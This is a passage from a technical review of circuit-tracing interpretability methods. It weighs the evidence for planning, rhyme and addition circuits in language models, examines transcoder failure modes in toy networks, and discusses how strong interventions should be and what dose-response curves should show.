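1. **Forward planning:** it causes the model to produce that word or concept later, more than one token ahead.
2. **Backward planning:** it causes the model to produce a context that suits that word or concept.

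For example, a model reading "The capital of Texas" might already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might stop it from saying "Austin" later. But the next word, "is", would be the same for any capital. The second condition fails unless the "Austin" representation also helps to cause "is".

The tests of both conditions used sentences in which a short word has to agree with a later one. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should produce "an" because "accountant" comes next. The *a/an* dataset had 458 examples, 105 of which needed "an". Qwen-3 14B produced "an" in over 80% of the examples that needed it, while the smallest models always produced "a".

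The graphs contained features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that excited features for saying "an". Hanna and Ameisen used a fixed rule to identify these planning features. A feature counted if it was active on the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word or had the word in five of its ten top-activating texts. They set the features to zero on examples a model got right, and to five times their normal activation on examples it got wrong.

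Zeroing the features made "an" less likely where it was correct, and boosting them made it much more likely where the model had failed. Neither intervention had much effect where "a" was correct. This makes sense if "a" is the default and the model needs the planned word mainly to override it, but the interventions still support the planning account only for "an".

The controls were better than in most case studies. Zeroing an equal number of randomly chosen features active on the same token sometimes reduced performance, but boosting them never produced the same improvement. The researchers also repeated the interventions with all other features frozen, so that the planning features could affect the output only directly. Zeroing then did less harm, and boosting made performance worse as often as better. So most of the effect depends on other features responding, as the graph implies, and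 a resemblance between "accountant" and "an" in the model's output weights isn't enough to explain it.

A second task makes it less plausible that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning. In a sentence about some dogs leaving, the model has to choose between "there is" and "there are" depending on how many remain. Interventions on 360 such examples gave similar results, again only for the less common form, "is". The smaller models could work out the right number but failed at agreement, writing things like "there are 1 dog".

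The interventions had little effect on a third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la" in 411 examples, so it did not support the account. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this mostly to a lack of planning features, which they suggest may be due to Qwen-3's limited Spanish. All three tasks tested the same idea, so this result helps readers interpret the two successes.

### Rhyming in Qwen-3

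Hanna and Ameisen also studied couplets, using 985 first lines on 43 topics. In the larger Qwen-3 models, they found a circuit in which features active near the end of the second line make the model attend back to the end of the first line. This attention brings rhyme features forward, and those features promote a rhyming word. The models seem to do little planning before they get near the end of the second line.

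They tested the parts of this circuit with strong interventions:

| Features changed | Where | Steering factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of line | Early in the second line | 5 | The line ended early |
| End of line | After the finished second line | −5 | The line carried on |
| End of line | End of the first line | −5 | The model rhymed less than 20% of the time |
| Near the end of a line | Early in the second line | 5 | The rhyme came more than two tokens early |
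| Near the end of a line | Throughout the second line | −5 | The model rhymed less than 20% of the time |
| Rhyme sound | End of the first line | −3 for the old sound, 7 for the new | The 8B and 14B models used the new rhyme about 40% of the time |

The early rhyme and the two rhyming rates below 20% come from the models larger than 0.6B. The 40% in the last row is better than it looks, since the 14B model produced a perfect rhyme only about 60% of the time without intervention. The two figures aren't quite comparable, though, because the steering experiments used couplets the model had already rhymed correctly.

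Another test intervened without using transcoder directions. The researchers found the five attention heads whose attention to the first line fell sharply when they suppressed the "near the end of a line" features. They then redirected only those heads' attention from the end of the first line to the marker that opens the text. Rhyming accuracy fell far below its original 100%, though less than when they suppressed the features. This result supports the circuit's attention step, which an attribution graph can't show by itself, and would be hard to explain as an artefact of the decoder directions.

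The rhyme features meet the condition for forward planning, because changing them at the end of the first line changes the rhyme at the end of the second. To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took the lines that models had written while steered toward a new rhyme and removed the last word. If the model had been preparing for the new rhyme, it should have been more likely to produce that rhyme after these lines than after the original ones. With steering still on, the 14B model and the smaller models in its family were about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after both sets of lines.

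Steering the 8B and 14B Qwen-3 models changed the middle of the line more than random sampling did, but the changed lines weren't clearly better suited to the new rhyme. A changed line is therefore not enough to show backward planning. Claude's new lines do read as if written with the new word in mind, and the same comparison would show whether they make that word easier to reach.

Hanna and Ameisen found some evidence of planning over a few words. In a minority of the larger models' couplets, a "say night" feature was active before the model wrote "in the night". Activating such features at three to seven times their original value in simple children's stories often made the model write the feature's word, sometimes in a fitting phrase. In one case, a sentence about a girl seeing a cat changed to say she saw it "in the night". Few outputs were coherent, contained the word and adapted the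 context, and the results depended on the steering strength. The larger models did this more often, so they suggest that such planning may become more reliable with scale.

### How researchers chose the cases

The published accounts are a selected sample of what the method produces. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that a graph gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, and their examples come from that quarter. They call this selection biased and present the cases to show that certain mechanisms exist, not to estimate how common they are.

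Suppose researchers draw graphs for 100 prompts, 25 of the graphs are clear enough to interpret, and interventions support 20 of those. We could use the 80% success rate among interpreted graphs to judge how far to trust a clear graph, and the 20% rate across all prompts to judge how often the method gives a supported explanation. The other 75 graphs wouldn't count as refuted, because nobody had a definite account of them to test.

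We can't get even the 80% from published case studies unless researchers also report the clear graphs that failed. Lindsey and colleagues chose their feature labels and groups before measuring the effects of interventions, and they tried to run those experiments only after settling on a case. This reduces the risk that they picked cases because the interventions worked, but they still had flexibility in choosing the intervention strength and range of layers.

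Smaller choices also favour clear results. Ameisen and colleagues tested most of their method on the 18-layer model but presented the addition results for Claude 3.5 Haiku because the patterns were clearer there. They added the prefix "calc:" because the 18-layer model adds much better with it, and kept it for Haiku to make the two comparable. These choices are reasonable for explaining a mechanism, but they probably make the published example cleaner than a typical one.

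The agreement tasks come closest to giving a usable success rate, because Hanna and Ameisen built whole datasets and reported a task that didn't work. Interventions supported planning in two of the three tasks, and only for the less common form in each. Hanna and Ameisen zeroed features only on examples the model got right and boosted them only on examples it got wrong, so the effect sizes don't apply to all prompts.

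### The supported accounts

| Account and model | Intervention | Result | Prompts | Controls and gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas is a step toward "Austin", Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Inhibit Texas and activate California, at a strength that varied between swaps | "Sacramento" | One sentence, several swaps | Other feature groups for comparison; no matched control described |
| The same account, Gemma-2 2B (Hanna and colleagues) | Texas × −4, California × 10 | "Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, "Sacramento" rose to 0.303 | One | Tests mainly the last steps |
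| Parallel paths to "basketball", 18-layer model (Ameisen and colleagues) | Ablate each path | Large effect on "basketball", smaller effect on the other path | One | No comparison with "football" described |
| Separate paths for last digit and size in 36+59, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Ameisen and colleagues) | Each supernode × −1 | 98 without "_6", 91 without "_9" | One | Each path serves as a comparison for the other; the account doesn't explain both new digits |
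| Addition features help predict a citation's year, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Replace "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" | 1995 became 1998 | One | Exact digit predicted; no matched control described |
| Shared antonym circuit, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Replace the operation, operand or language | The matching part of the answer changed | One sentence in three languages | English features tested in other languages; the graph omits an attention step |
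| Late features set the output language, small multilingual models (Harrasse and colleagues) | Suppress one language's features and substitute another's | The output language changed | Illustrated with one sentence in three languages | Similar circuits across training mixtures; the features are close to the output |
| "Rabbit" is planned at the newline, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Suppress "rabbit" and "habit", inject "green" | The final word changed only with steering at the newline | One poem | Same change tried at other tokens; strength not documented |
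| The model writes toward an injected word, Claude 3.5 Haiku (Lindsey and colleagues) | Inject "rabbit" or "green" | The line ended in the injected word in 70% of cases | 25 random poems | Doesn't measure how often the model plans unprompted |
| A planned word determines "an" or "is", Qwen-3 (Hanna and Ameisen) | Planning features × 0 or × 5 | "An" and "is" changed as predicted, "a" and "are" hardly at all | 458 for *a/an*, 360 for *is/are* | Random features and direct effects tested; the Spanish task failed |
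| Rhyme features set the next rhyme, Qwen-3 8B and 14B (Hanna and Ameisen) | Old rhyme × −3, new rhyme × 7 | New rhyme about 40% of the time | Couplets that the model already rhymed | Strengths found by manual search; no clear backward planning |

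## Which circuit accounts have been contradicted or left undecided?

Circuit accounts have been contradicted most clearly in toy networks, where researchers know the true mechanism because they chose it. Contested accounts of real language models mostly conflict with the results of another method, and it is often unclear which is right.

### A transcoder that memorizes an input

Olah's absolute-value network, whose transcoder learned a shortcut for one repeated input, has two neurons per coordinate:

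$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

When the training inputs are all random, the transcoder learns these neurons almost exactly. The shortcut appears when the training data often repeat the input $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. Olah calls it a "datapoint feature", and it adds the following to the output:

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

For example, let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$. On the repeated input, $p \cdot x$ is 3, so the feature has an activation of 1 and outputs all of $p$. If only one or two of those coordinates are 1 and the rest are 0, the feature does not activate. The features for the three separate coordinates shift so that they no longer activate on $p$.

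Now lower the first coordinate of $p$ from 1 to 0.9. The first three outputs of the real network become (0.9, 1, 1). The datapoint feature's activation falls to 0.9, so the transcoder gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9). The Jacobians at $p$ describe all such small changes at once. For the first three coordinates, they are

$$J_{MLP} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{TC} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

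Datapoint features need both repeated training data and a sparsity penalty, and Olah found that the product of the two determined whether they formed. Internet text repeats many passages, so real transcoders easily meet the first condition. A datapoint feature isn't a mistake if the original network also memorized the passage, but we can't tell whether it did just from seeing the feature in a graph.

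Olah also tried a remedy called Jacobian matching, which penalizes the squared difference between the two Jacobians during training. In the example above the penalty would be 6, since six entries are 1 instead of 0. Whole Jacobians are very expensive to compute, so training instead compares how the MLP and the transcoder respond to a random vector $v$:

$$\lVert J_{MLP}\,v - J_{TC}\,v \rVert^2$$

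This is effectively a tiny intervention at every training step. It removed the datapoint feature, but the features for the three coordinates stayed slightly rotated.

It is unclear how well Jacobian matching would work in a language model. A transcoder can achieve a match artificially by learning features with large weights and very negative biases, which have steep slopes but are barely active. Olah also argues that a perfect match isn't the right goal. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian contains one large component for that feature and nine small ones that a good explanation should leave out. Even a transcoder with the right slopes on its training inputs could respond wrongly to the large changes researchers make when steering.

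### A circuit that loses its middle step

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a failure specific to CLTs. The researchers built a network by hand that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false. XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

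The second layer has one, which gives the answer:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

| Input (a, b, c, d) | e + f | g + h | i |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The inputs, intermediate values and answer each have their own direction in the residual stream, so it is clear what the second layer reads. It needs the first layer's results to compute the answer.

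The researchers trained a CLT and a PLT on all 16 possible inputs, and both reconstructed every output perfectly. The PLT's second-layer features read only e, f, g and h, as the real neuron does. The CLT used no second-layer features. Eight of its first-layer features form a lookup table. Four detect the four inputs for which the answer is true, and each writes both the intermediate values and the answer. The other four detect that one of the XORs is false. A graph drawn from this CLT would go straight from the inputs to the answer.

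To show that this account is wrong, the researchers ablated the real second-layer neuron, after which no component produced the answer. Cutting the connection between the two layers also stopped the network from working.

The usual test of a CLT feature would not have exposed the mistake. Suppose the input is (1, −1, 1, −1), and we compare the answer the CLT's account predicts with the answer the original network computes.

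| Intervention | i according to the CLT | i in the original network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Ablate the lookup feature, removing e and g, and let the second layer respond | 0 | 0 |
| Remove only e before the second layer reads it | 1 | 0 |

Ablating the lookup feature gives the predicted result because it removes the real intermediate values along with the shortcut. Removing only e exposes the error, but the CLT's graph alone doesn't show that e matters. To find a skipped step, researchers need a hypothesis about it from another source, such as a PLT or the network's own neurons.

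### Why the sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

A CLT's sparsity penalty depends on a feature's activation and on the length of all its decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of $N$ layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{N}$. Using a separate feature for each layer would give a total length of $N$, which for twelve layers is 12 rather than about 3.5. Some CLTs instead limit the number of active features, so a feature's writes to extra layers don't count against the limit.

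In the XOR network, the lookup feature writes three values of 1 (for e, g and i), so its joined decoder has length $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. A first-layer feature that writes e and g plus a second-layer feature that writes i would have a total length of $\sqrt{2} + 1$, or about 2.4. Both options reconstruct the outputs perfectly, so training favours the lookup shortcut, which has the smaller length.

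The researchers suggest adding up the decoder lengths layer by layer instead. By the same calculation, this would raise the lookup feature's penalty to 2.4, so the shortcut would lose its advantage, but the faithful version's penalty would be no lower. A reader of an early write-up had already tried such a penalty on CLTs for Qwen-3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers. Another suggestion is to let each feature write only to the next few layers, which would prevent the longest shortcuts but still allow short ones.

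Other readers questioned what the toy example proves. One argued that a single layer could compute this function, so it might not matter that the CLT uses one layer. But the original network uses two, and the CLT is meant to explain that network. Another reader wanted to see inputs on which the CLT gives the wrong output, because he thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs.

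Such inputs aren't hard to find if the lookup features have a simple form. Suppose the one for (1, −1, 1, −1) is

$$\text{ReLU}\left(\frac{a - b + c - d - 2}{2}\right)$$

This feature equals 1 on its own input and 0 on the other fifteen. On the intermediate input (1, −0.5, 1, −0.5), it equals 0.5. The real network gives e = 0.5 and g = 0.5, as the feature predicts, but i = ReLU(0.5 + 0.5 − 1) = 0 instead of 0.5. The researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than the right output on new inputs, because two different methods of multiplication can agree on every input. That is true, but an intervention on the intermediate steps could still distinguish the two methods.

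The toy network has only 16 inputs, which makes a lookup table unusually cheap. In a language model, a shortcut might need far too many features to be worth learning. (Small circuits that researchers prune out of networks with mostly zero weights can also give the right outputs by a different route from the full network.)

### Early layers in real CLTs

The researchers looked in two real models for the same pattern, which they call depth collapse. For GPT-2 Small, they trained CLTs and PLTs with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the PLT's active features were spread fairly evenly across layers. In attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of the CLT's contribution to the top output came from the first two layers. With a PLT, the contribution grew roughly in line with depth.

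We would expect this both if CLTs skip intermediate steps and if they work as intended. When several layers reinforce a feature, a CLT is supposed to represent it only once, most naturally in the earliest layer. The measurements can't distinguish a feature that persists through ten layers from a shortcut that bypasses nine of them.

Researchers could test whether the layers merely reinforce the same feature or a later layer turns an intermediate result into something new by blocking what one layer passes to the next. The behaviour should survive in the first case and break in the second.

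On the Copenhagen prompt, the PLT has a loop between Copenhagen and Denmark features that the CLT graph leaves out. The loop may be a real part of the original 18-layer model's computation or something that only the PLT does. To find out, researchers could remove the Denmark direction between two layers of the original model and record whether the later MLPs write less along the Copenhagen direction.

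### The MIT license

The most detailed disagreement between a CLT and a PLT concerns the MIT license, a software license found in a huge number of code files. After the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell" with almost 100% probability.

In the PLT graph, two groups of late features combine to produce the word "sell". One promotes any form of the word, including "sold" and "sale". The other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more of them, such as "edit", "build" and "install". On this account, the model's general grammar circuits stay active while it recites the license, and memorization adds a correction.

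The CLT graph also has a feature for forms of "sell", but no counterpart to the verb features. Most of its paths lead directly to features in the first two layers that identify particular tokens or are active on almost any text, which suggests pure memorization. Whether the model relies on memorization or grammar matters for predicting how it would handle a reworded license, since general grammar would still help but a memorized sequence might not.

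The researchers tested whether the verb features are general. They had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features were active where expected on 11 of the 20 verb prompts and on none of the controls. Steering the features at a strength of −0.7 on the license prompt changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The same intervention on an invented license, which also contains a list of verbs, shifted the predictions to words like "publishing" and "printing".

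These results show that the features aren't specific to the MIT license, which makes it harder to defend a CLT that has absorbed them into a license feature. The results are weaker evidence about how the model produces "sell". The two steered features are in layers 22 and 25, and layer 25 is the last one in Gemma-2-2B, so part of the effect on the logits is direct. If −0.7 is a multiple of the normal activation, the intervention also reverses the sign of the features' activations.

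The two graphs differ mainly on why the late MLPs write in the "present-tense verb" direction, not on whether they do. In the PLT graph, the MLP writes in this direction because it has detected a list of verbs, whereas in the CLT graph, detecting the license is enough. A CLT could match the write itself by giving an early license feature a suitable decoder vector in layer 22. A better test would therefore suppress the features that carry information about the verb list into layer 22 and measure what the real MLP there writes.

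The researchers acknowledge that the PLT may be the wrong one. Gemma-2-2B might use a shallow lookup for this passage, in which case the CLT represents it correctly and the PLT shows intermediate steps that the model doesn't take. One reader objected more mildly that this particular CLT may only have missed a feature. The researchers answered that this was their point, because the sparsity penalty makes CLTs more likely to miss features in the middle layers. But one example can't show how often this happens, and the two dictionaries came from different groups and may differ in other ways.

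Simple ablations of the CLT's features probably won't settle it either. In *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026), which compares methods for finding small circuits in CLT graphs, most features had no effect when ablated individually. On average, only about 185 features for Gemma-2-2B and 255 for Llama-3.2-1B had any effect. The researchers attribute this to redundancy. When null results are this common, a single one is very weak evidence that the graph is wrong.

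### Comparing years in GPT-2

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, a study by the AI interpretability company Goodfire, checks a new method, circuit tracing, on a mechanism that researchers already understood. Given a prompt like "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", GPT-2 Small should continue with a number greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna, Liu and Variengien had used interventions to find MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

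Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features and drew a graph for the 1711 prompt. They selected the features with the most influence on the top ten answers. They then varied the starting year across about 100 prompts and multiplied each feature's decoder vectors by the unembedding vectors to calculate how much the feature directly promotes each possible answer.

| Feature's behaviour | Fits the known mechanism? |
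|---|---|
| Promotes large years, especially above 60, almost regardless of the starting year | Partly, since it can promote 62 even after 90 |
| Active only for starting years from 6 to 14, promotes answers from 10 to about 30 | Yes, but only in a narrow range |
| Active only for the starting year 11, promotes answers near 11 | Looks like an entry in a lookup table |
| Active for starting years below 27, promotes small answers | No, it works against the right answer |
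| Promotes even answers after odd starting years | No obvious role |
| Promotes multiples of 5 | No obvious role |

The parity feature, which promotes even answers, was the most surprising. Of the 146 features, it had the sixth-largest influence on the answer "20". It also responds to ordinary text just before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposition in general, with odd and even numbers as one example. The feature could also be described as representing "a number of the other parity" or "the second item in a pair", but neither description explains why parity would help the model compare years.

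Goodfire's study includes no ablation or steering. The features come from the CLT, and what they promote is calculated from their decoder vectors, so the results describe the replacement model. Whether GPT-2 computes parity on these prompts is still undecided. Since the contributions in a local replacement model must add up to the original's output, another feature or an error term could cancel the parity feature's effect.

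Two easy checks would provide more evidence. The first is whether GPT-2 gives even years a higher probability after odd starting years. If it doesn't, the feature has little practical importance here, even if it is real. The second is to measure the real MLP's output along the parity feature's decoder direction as the starting year changes. If that output doesn't alternate between odd and even years, the feature doesn't describe what GPT-2 does.

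Some of the other differences may come from the choice of prompt. Goodfire picked the features using the year 1711, so it isn't surprising that several work only near 11 or that one switches from suppressing to promoting at about 12. Averaging over many starting years, as the earlier study did, might remove the odder features. Lindsey and colleagues think the narrow features probably result from training for sparsity, because a transcoder can activate fewer features by using a specialized one for each range of inputs.

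### Addition by lookup table or by rotation

The same question arises for addition, where graphs contain lookup features such as "_6 + _9". On the rival helix account, which comes from Kantamneni and Tegmark, the last digit of a number $n$ corresponds to a position on a circle,

$$\left(\cos \frac{2\pi n}{10},\ \sin \frac{2\pi n}{10}\right)$$

and the model adds two digits by adding their angles. A 6 is at 216° and a 9 is at 324°. Their sum is 540°, which is the same position as 180°, and that is where 5 is. Circles with other periods, such as 2, 5 and 100, supply more information about the number.

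Kantamneni and Tegmark kept only a few dimensions like these and found that much of the models' ability to add remained. But some CLT features don't fit the pattern, such as one for sums that start with 95, so the helix may also be an incomplete description.

The addition interventions support separate paths for the last digit and the size of the sum, but they don't establish which description is right. In the citation test, "_9 + _9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998, which fits both descriptions. The rotation account also predicts a final 8, since twice 324° is equivalent to 288°, the position of 8.

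Researchers could separate the two accounts by moving one of the inputs around the circle in small steps inside the original model. The MLP's output should turn steadily if it adds angles, but stay nearly constant and then change quickly if it uses a lookup table with thresholds. The difference might be hard to see with only ten digits, because a blend of two neighbouring lookup features looks much like a position halfway between them.

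Both descriptions could also be partly right. Transcoder training rewards a dictionary for preserving information, but not the shape in which the network stores it. A transcoder could therefore represent a smooth rotation as a hundred lookup features, each correct for one pair of digits. Lindsey and colleagues compare a graph to an execution trace. One graph can show how the model adds 57 and 39, but a general method for adding any two numbers can be seen only by comparing many prompts.

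Lindsey and colleagues found something similar with rhymes. To rhyme with "bent", models seem to combine features for words that end in "-nt", "-en" and "-es" with a feature for the rhyme itself. The model itself may combine several rough rules to choose the answer, or the transcoder may have split a single rhyme representation into several features. The researchers don't settle which explanation is right.

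### Do "reasoning features" track reasoning?

Individual features can also be mislabeled before anyone draws a circuit. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features that appear to represent reasoning. Researchers often find such features by comparing worked solutions with ordinary text and choosing the features whose activations differ most. But worked solutions also contain many words like "wait" and "let", so a feature that only detects these words would pass the same test.

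Ma and colleagues took the top 100 features in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. They inserted a few of the words or phrases that most activated each feature into ordinary text that contained no reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the features became clearly more active, depending on the combination.

These percentages are higher because they include small effects and because each feature is classified by its strongest result across several ways of inserting the words. The percentages for large effects alone are between 23% and 66% in the main experiments, which is still high enough to make activation differences poor evidence for a "reasoning" label.

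Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples for 248 of the features that did not respond to inserted words. It wrote texts that contained no reasoning but still activated the feature, and reworded real reasoning so that the feature barely activated. It found both kinds of counterexample for all 248 features, so none met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. But the definition is very strict, and a persistent search might find counterexamples for almost any feature. Running the same search on features with well-established labels would show how demanding the test is.

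They also offer a mathematical reason to expect such features. Suppose activations during reasoning contain a fixed cue of strength $a$, such as the word "wait", and a more varied part of strength $b$ spread over $m$ dimensions. With an ordinary sparsity penalty of size $\lambda$, and even with a perfect dictionary, the expected share of the varied part's energy that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda \sqrt{m}}{2b}$$

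For $\lambda = 0.5$ and $a = b = 1$, the cue's coordinate falls from 1 to 0.75 however large $m$ is. The varied part does much worse:

| Dimensions | Largest share of the varied part that survives |
|---|---|
| 16 | 48% |
| 64 | 5% |
| 144 | 0.3% |

The penalty applies to each small coordinate separately, so it removes a signal spread over many dimensions and keeps a concentrated one. The two toy networks show a related effect, in which the penalty favours a compact shortcut over several active features.

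Most of these experiments change the text rather than the network, so they refute claims about what activates a feature but don't show what the feature does. A feature that detects "wait" might still play an important part in causing the model to check its work.

Ma and colleagues steered three features in Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, adding twice the largest activation they had seen on reasoning text. They measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions.

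| Accuracy on | No steering | Feature 1053 steered | Feature 0 steered | Feature 578 steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The paper's abstract describes these changes as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with the results for features 1053 and 0. Random guessing on GPQA's four-option questions would give 25% accuracy, so an accuracy of 13.6% suggests that the steered model often failed to give a usable answer. The intervention was probably strong enough to disrupt the model in general, so these results are weak evidence about whether the features take part in reasoning.

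### Refuted, in conflict or untested

Researchers have clearly refuted the proposed mechanism only in the two accounts of toy models. This doesn't show that accounts of real models are mostly right, because refuting a circuit requires a precise rival account or a known answer, and researchers rarely have either for a language model. They also tend to publish graphs that they could interpret and confirm.

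Some graphs leave the main question open. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, its graph traces the answer "B" to a feature on the tokens after option B. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. Interventions showed that three features for correct answers are crucial, but these features seem to work by directing attention, which the graph treats as fixed.

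In the table, "refuted" means the result of changing the network or its input contradicted the account. "In conflict" means another method gives a different account and no intervention described here decides between them. "Untested" means the claim has not yet been tested in the original model.

| Account | Status | Basis | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A transcoder's datapoint feature explains the absolute-value network (Olah) | Refuted | The network and transcoder respond differently to small input changes | Already settled, because the mechanism is known |
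| A CLT's one-step circuit explains the XOR network | Refuted | Ablating the second-layer neuron or its inputs breaks the network | Already settled, because the mechanism is known |
| Certain SAE features detect reasoning (Ma and colleagues) | Label refuted for many features; role in the network untested | Inserted words activate them and rewording silences them | Ablation at normal strength, with a matched control |
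| Gemma-2-2B completes the MIT license by pure memorization | In conflict | The PLT graph includes general verb features, which affect the output when steered | Suppress information about the verb list and measure the real MLP's output |
| Copenhagen features act without a loop through Denmark | In conflict | The loop appears with a PLT but not with a CLT | Block the Denmark direction between layers |
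| Models add with lookup tables (Lindsey and colleagues) | In conflict | Other evidence points to rotation on a helix | Move an input around the circle in small steps |
| GPT-2 compares years with many narrow features (Goodfire) | In conflict | Earlier interventions found neurons that work over a wider range | Build graphs from many starting years and ablate the shared features |
| GPT-2 uses parity when comparing years (Goodfire) | Untested | Calculated from the CLT's decoder vectors | Check for alternation in the real MLP's output |
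| Several partial spelling rules combine to produce a rhyme (Lindsey and colleagues) | Untested | The pattern may come from feature splitting | Test whether each rule has a separate effect on new words |
| Attention selects the right option in a multiple-choice question | Partly tested | Interventions show that "correct answer" features matter | Change the attention patterns directly |

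## How strong should the intervention be, and what should the dose-response curve show?

An intervention should be strong enough to have a measurable effect but keep the feature within the range of activations it has on ordinary text. Testing one strength is rarely enough, because a graph implies a particular effect at every strength. Plotting effect against strength gives a dose-response curve, whose slope and shape we can compare with the predicted ones.

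### The curve for the toy chain

In the toy chain from A to B to C to token X, A has a normal value of 4. If we set it to $a$ instead, the graph implies

$$B = \max(0,\ 0.5a + 1), \qquad C = 0.4B + 0.8, \qquad L = 1.5\,C$$

where $L$ is C's contribution to X's logit. Each unit we take away from A costs X 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.3 logits, so ablation costs 1.2. At $a = -2$, B shuts off and the loss reaches 1.8. It stays at 1.8 however far we push A below that, because B can't fall below zero.

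In another hypothetical network, A plays no part in the answer, but a unit that is inactive on ordinary text lowers X's logit by 0.6 for each 1.0 that A falls below −1.

| Steering factor | Value of A | Loss implied by the graph | Loss in the network with the silent unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | −1.2 (a gain) | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | −2 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
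| −1 | −4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| −2 | −8 | 1.8 | 4.2 |

Testing only at a factor of −1 would seem to confirm the graph in both networks. Testing at any of the other strengths, including plain ablation, would distinguish the two networks.

The point where the curve levels off also affects what counts as a success. Suppose X leads the second-ranked token by 2 logits, and A has no effect on that token. According to the graph, no reduction in A can change the answer, because X can lose at most 1.8 logits. If multiplying A by −10 changes the answer, the result contradicts the graph, although a case study might well present it as confirmation. With a lead of 1 logit, the answer should change once A falls below about 0.67, which is roughly 0.17 times its original value.

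Plotting logits is better than plotting probabilities. If X has a single competitor and leads it by 5 logits, losing 1.2 logits lowers X's probability from 99.3% to 97.8%. With a lead of 1 logit, the same loss lowers it from 73% to 45%. The feature contributes equally in both cases, but the probability curve looks almost flat in the first.

For a real graph, researchers should get the predicted curve by running the local replacement model at each intervention strength. Multiplying the edges gives the slope near the normal run, but it misses features that turn on or off as the strength changes.

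### Curves that don't match

| Observed curve | What it may mean |
|---|---|
| Steeper than predicted | The feature also acts by routes missing from the graph, or the real MLP responds more strongly than the transcoder |
| Flatter than predicted | The real MLP responds partly to another signal, later layers compensate, or rescaling dampens the change |
| Flat at first, then steep | A parallel path covers small losses, the network ignores small changes, or a normally silent pathway becomes active |
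| Reverses direction | The intervention activates something with the opposite effect, or it is disrupting the network in general |

Error nodes are one reason for a steeper curve. The local replacement model holds them constant, but in the original network the part of the computation they represent can also respond to the intervention.

A flat curve is harder to interpret. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) points out that dependencies in neural networks are generally not transitive, so A can affect B and B can affect C without A affecting C. In the toy chain, this would happen if C responded to B only when B was below 0.5. Ablating A lowers B from 3 to 1, which isn't enough to change C. The curve would stay flat until A fell below −1, even though both edges were real.

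On the high side, rescaling alone can bend the curve. Suppose we inject a feature whose direction is at right angles to the residual stream vector, and the added vector is $r$ times as long as that vector. After the network divides by the new length, the injected signal has a strength proportional to

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

The injected signal is 0.71 at $r = 1$ and 0.97 at $r = 4$, so quadrupling the dose increases the signal by only 37%. Everything else in the stream shrinks, by 29% at $r = 1$ and by 76% at $r = 4$. A very strong injection can weaken the signals that the injected feature is supposed to combine with, and the predicted token may become less likely again.

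### How researchers choose the strength

Ameisen and colleagues describe their steering factors as "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note that some published experiments on Claude multiply features by as much as 15.

Ameisen and colleagues attribute the need for such strong doses to interventions capturing only part of a mechanism, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly the required dose grows. If the chosen features carry a fraction $f$ of a signal, a steering factor $M$ removes $(1 - M)f$ of it, so removing all of it takes

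$$M = 1 - \frac{1}{f}$$

A feature that carries half of the signal must be multiplied by −1 to cancel the whole signal, and one that carries a sixth must be multiplied by −5. This could explain why the single "say _A" feature on the acronym prompt needed a factor of −5.

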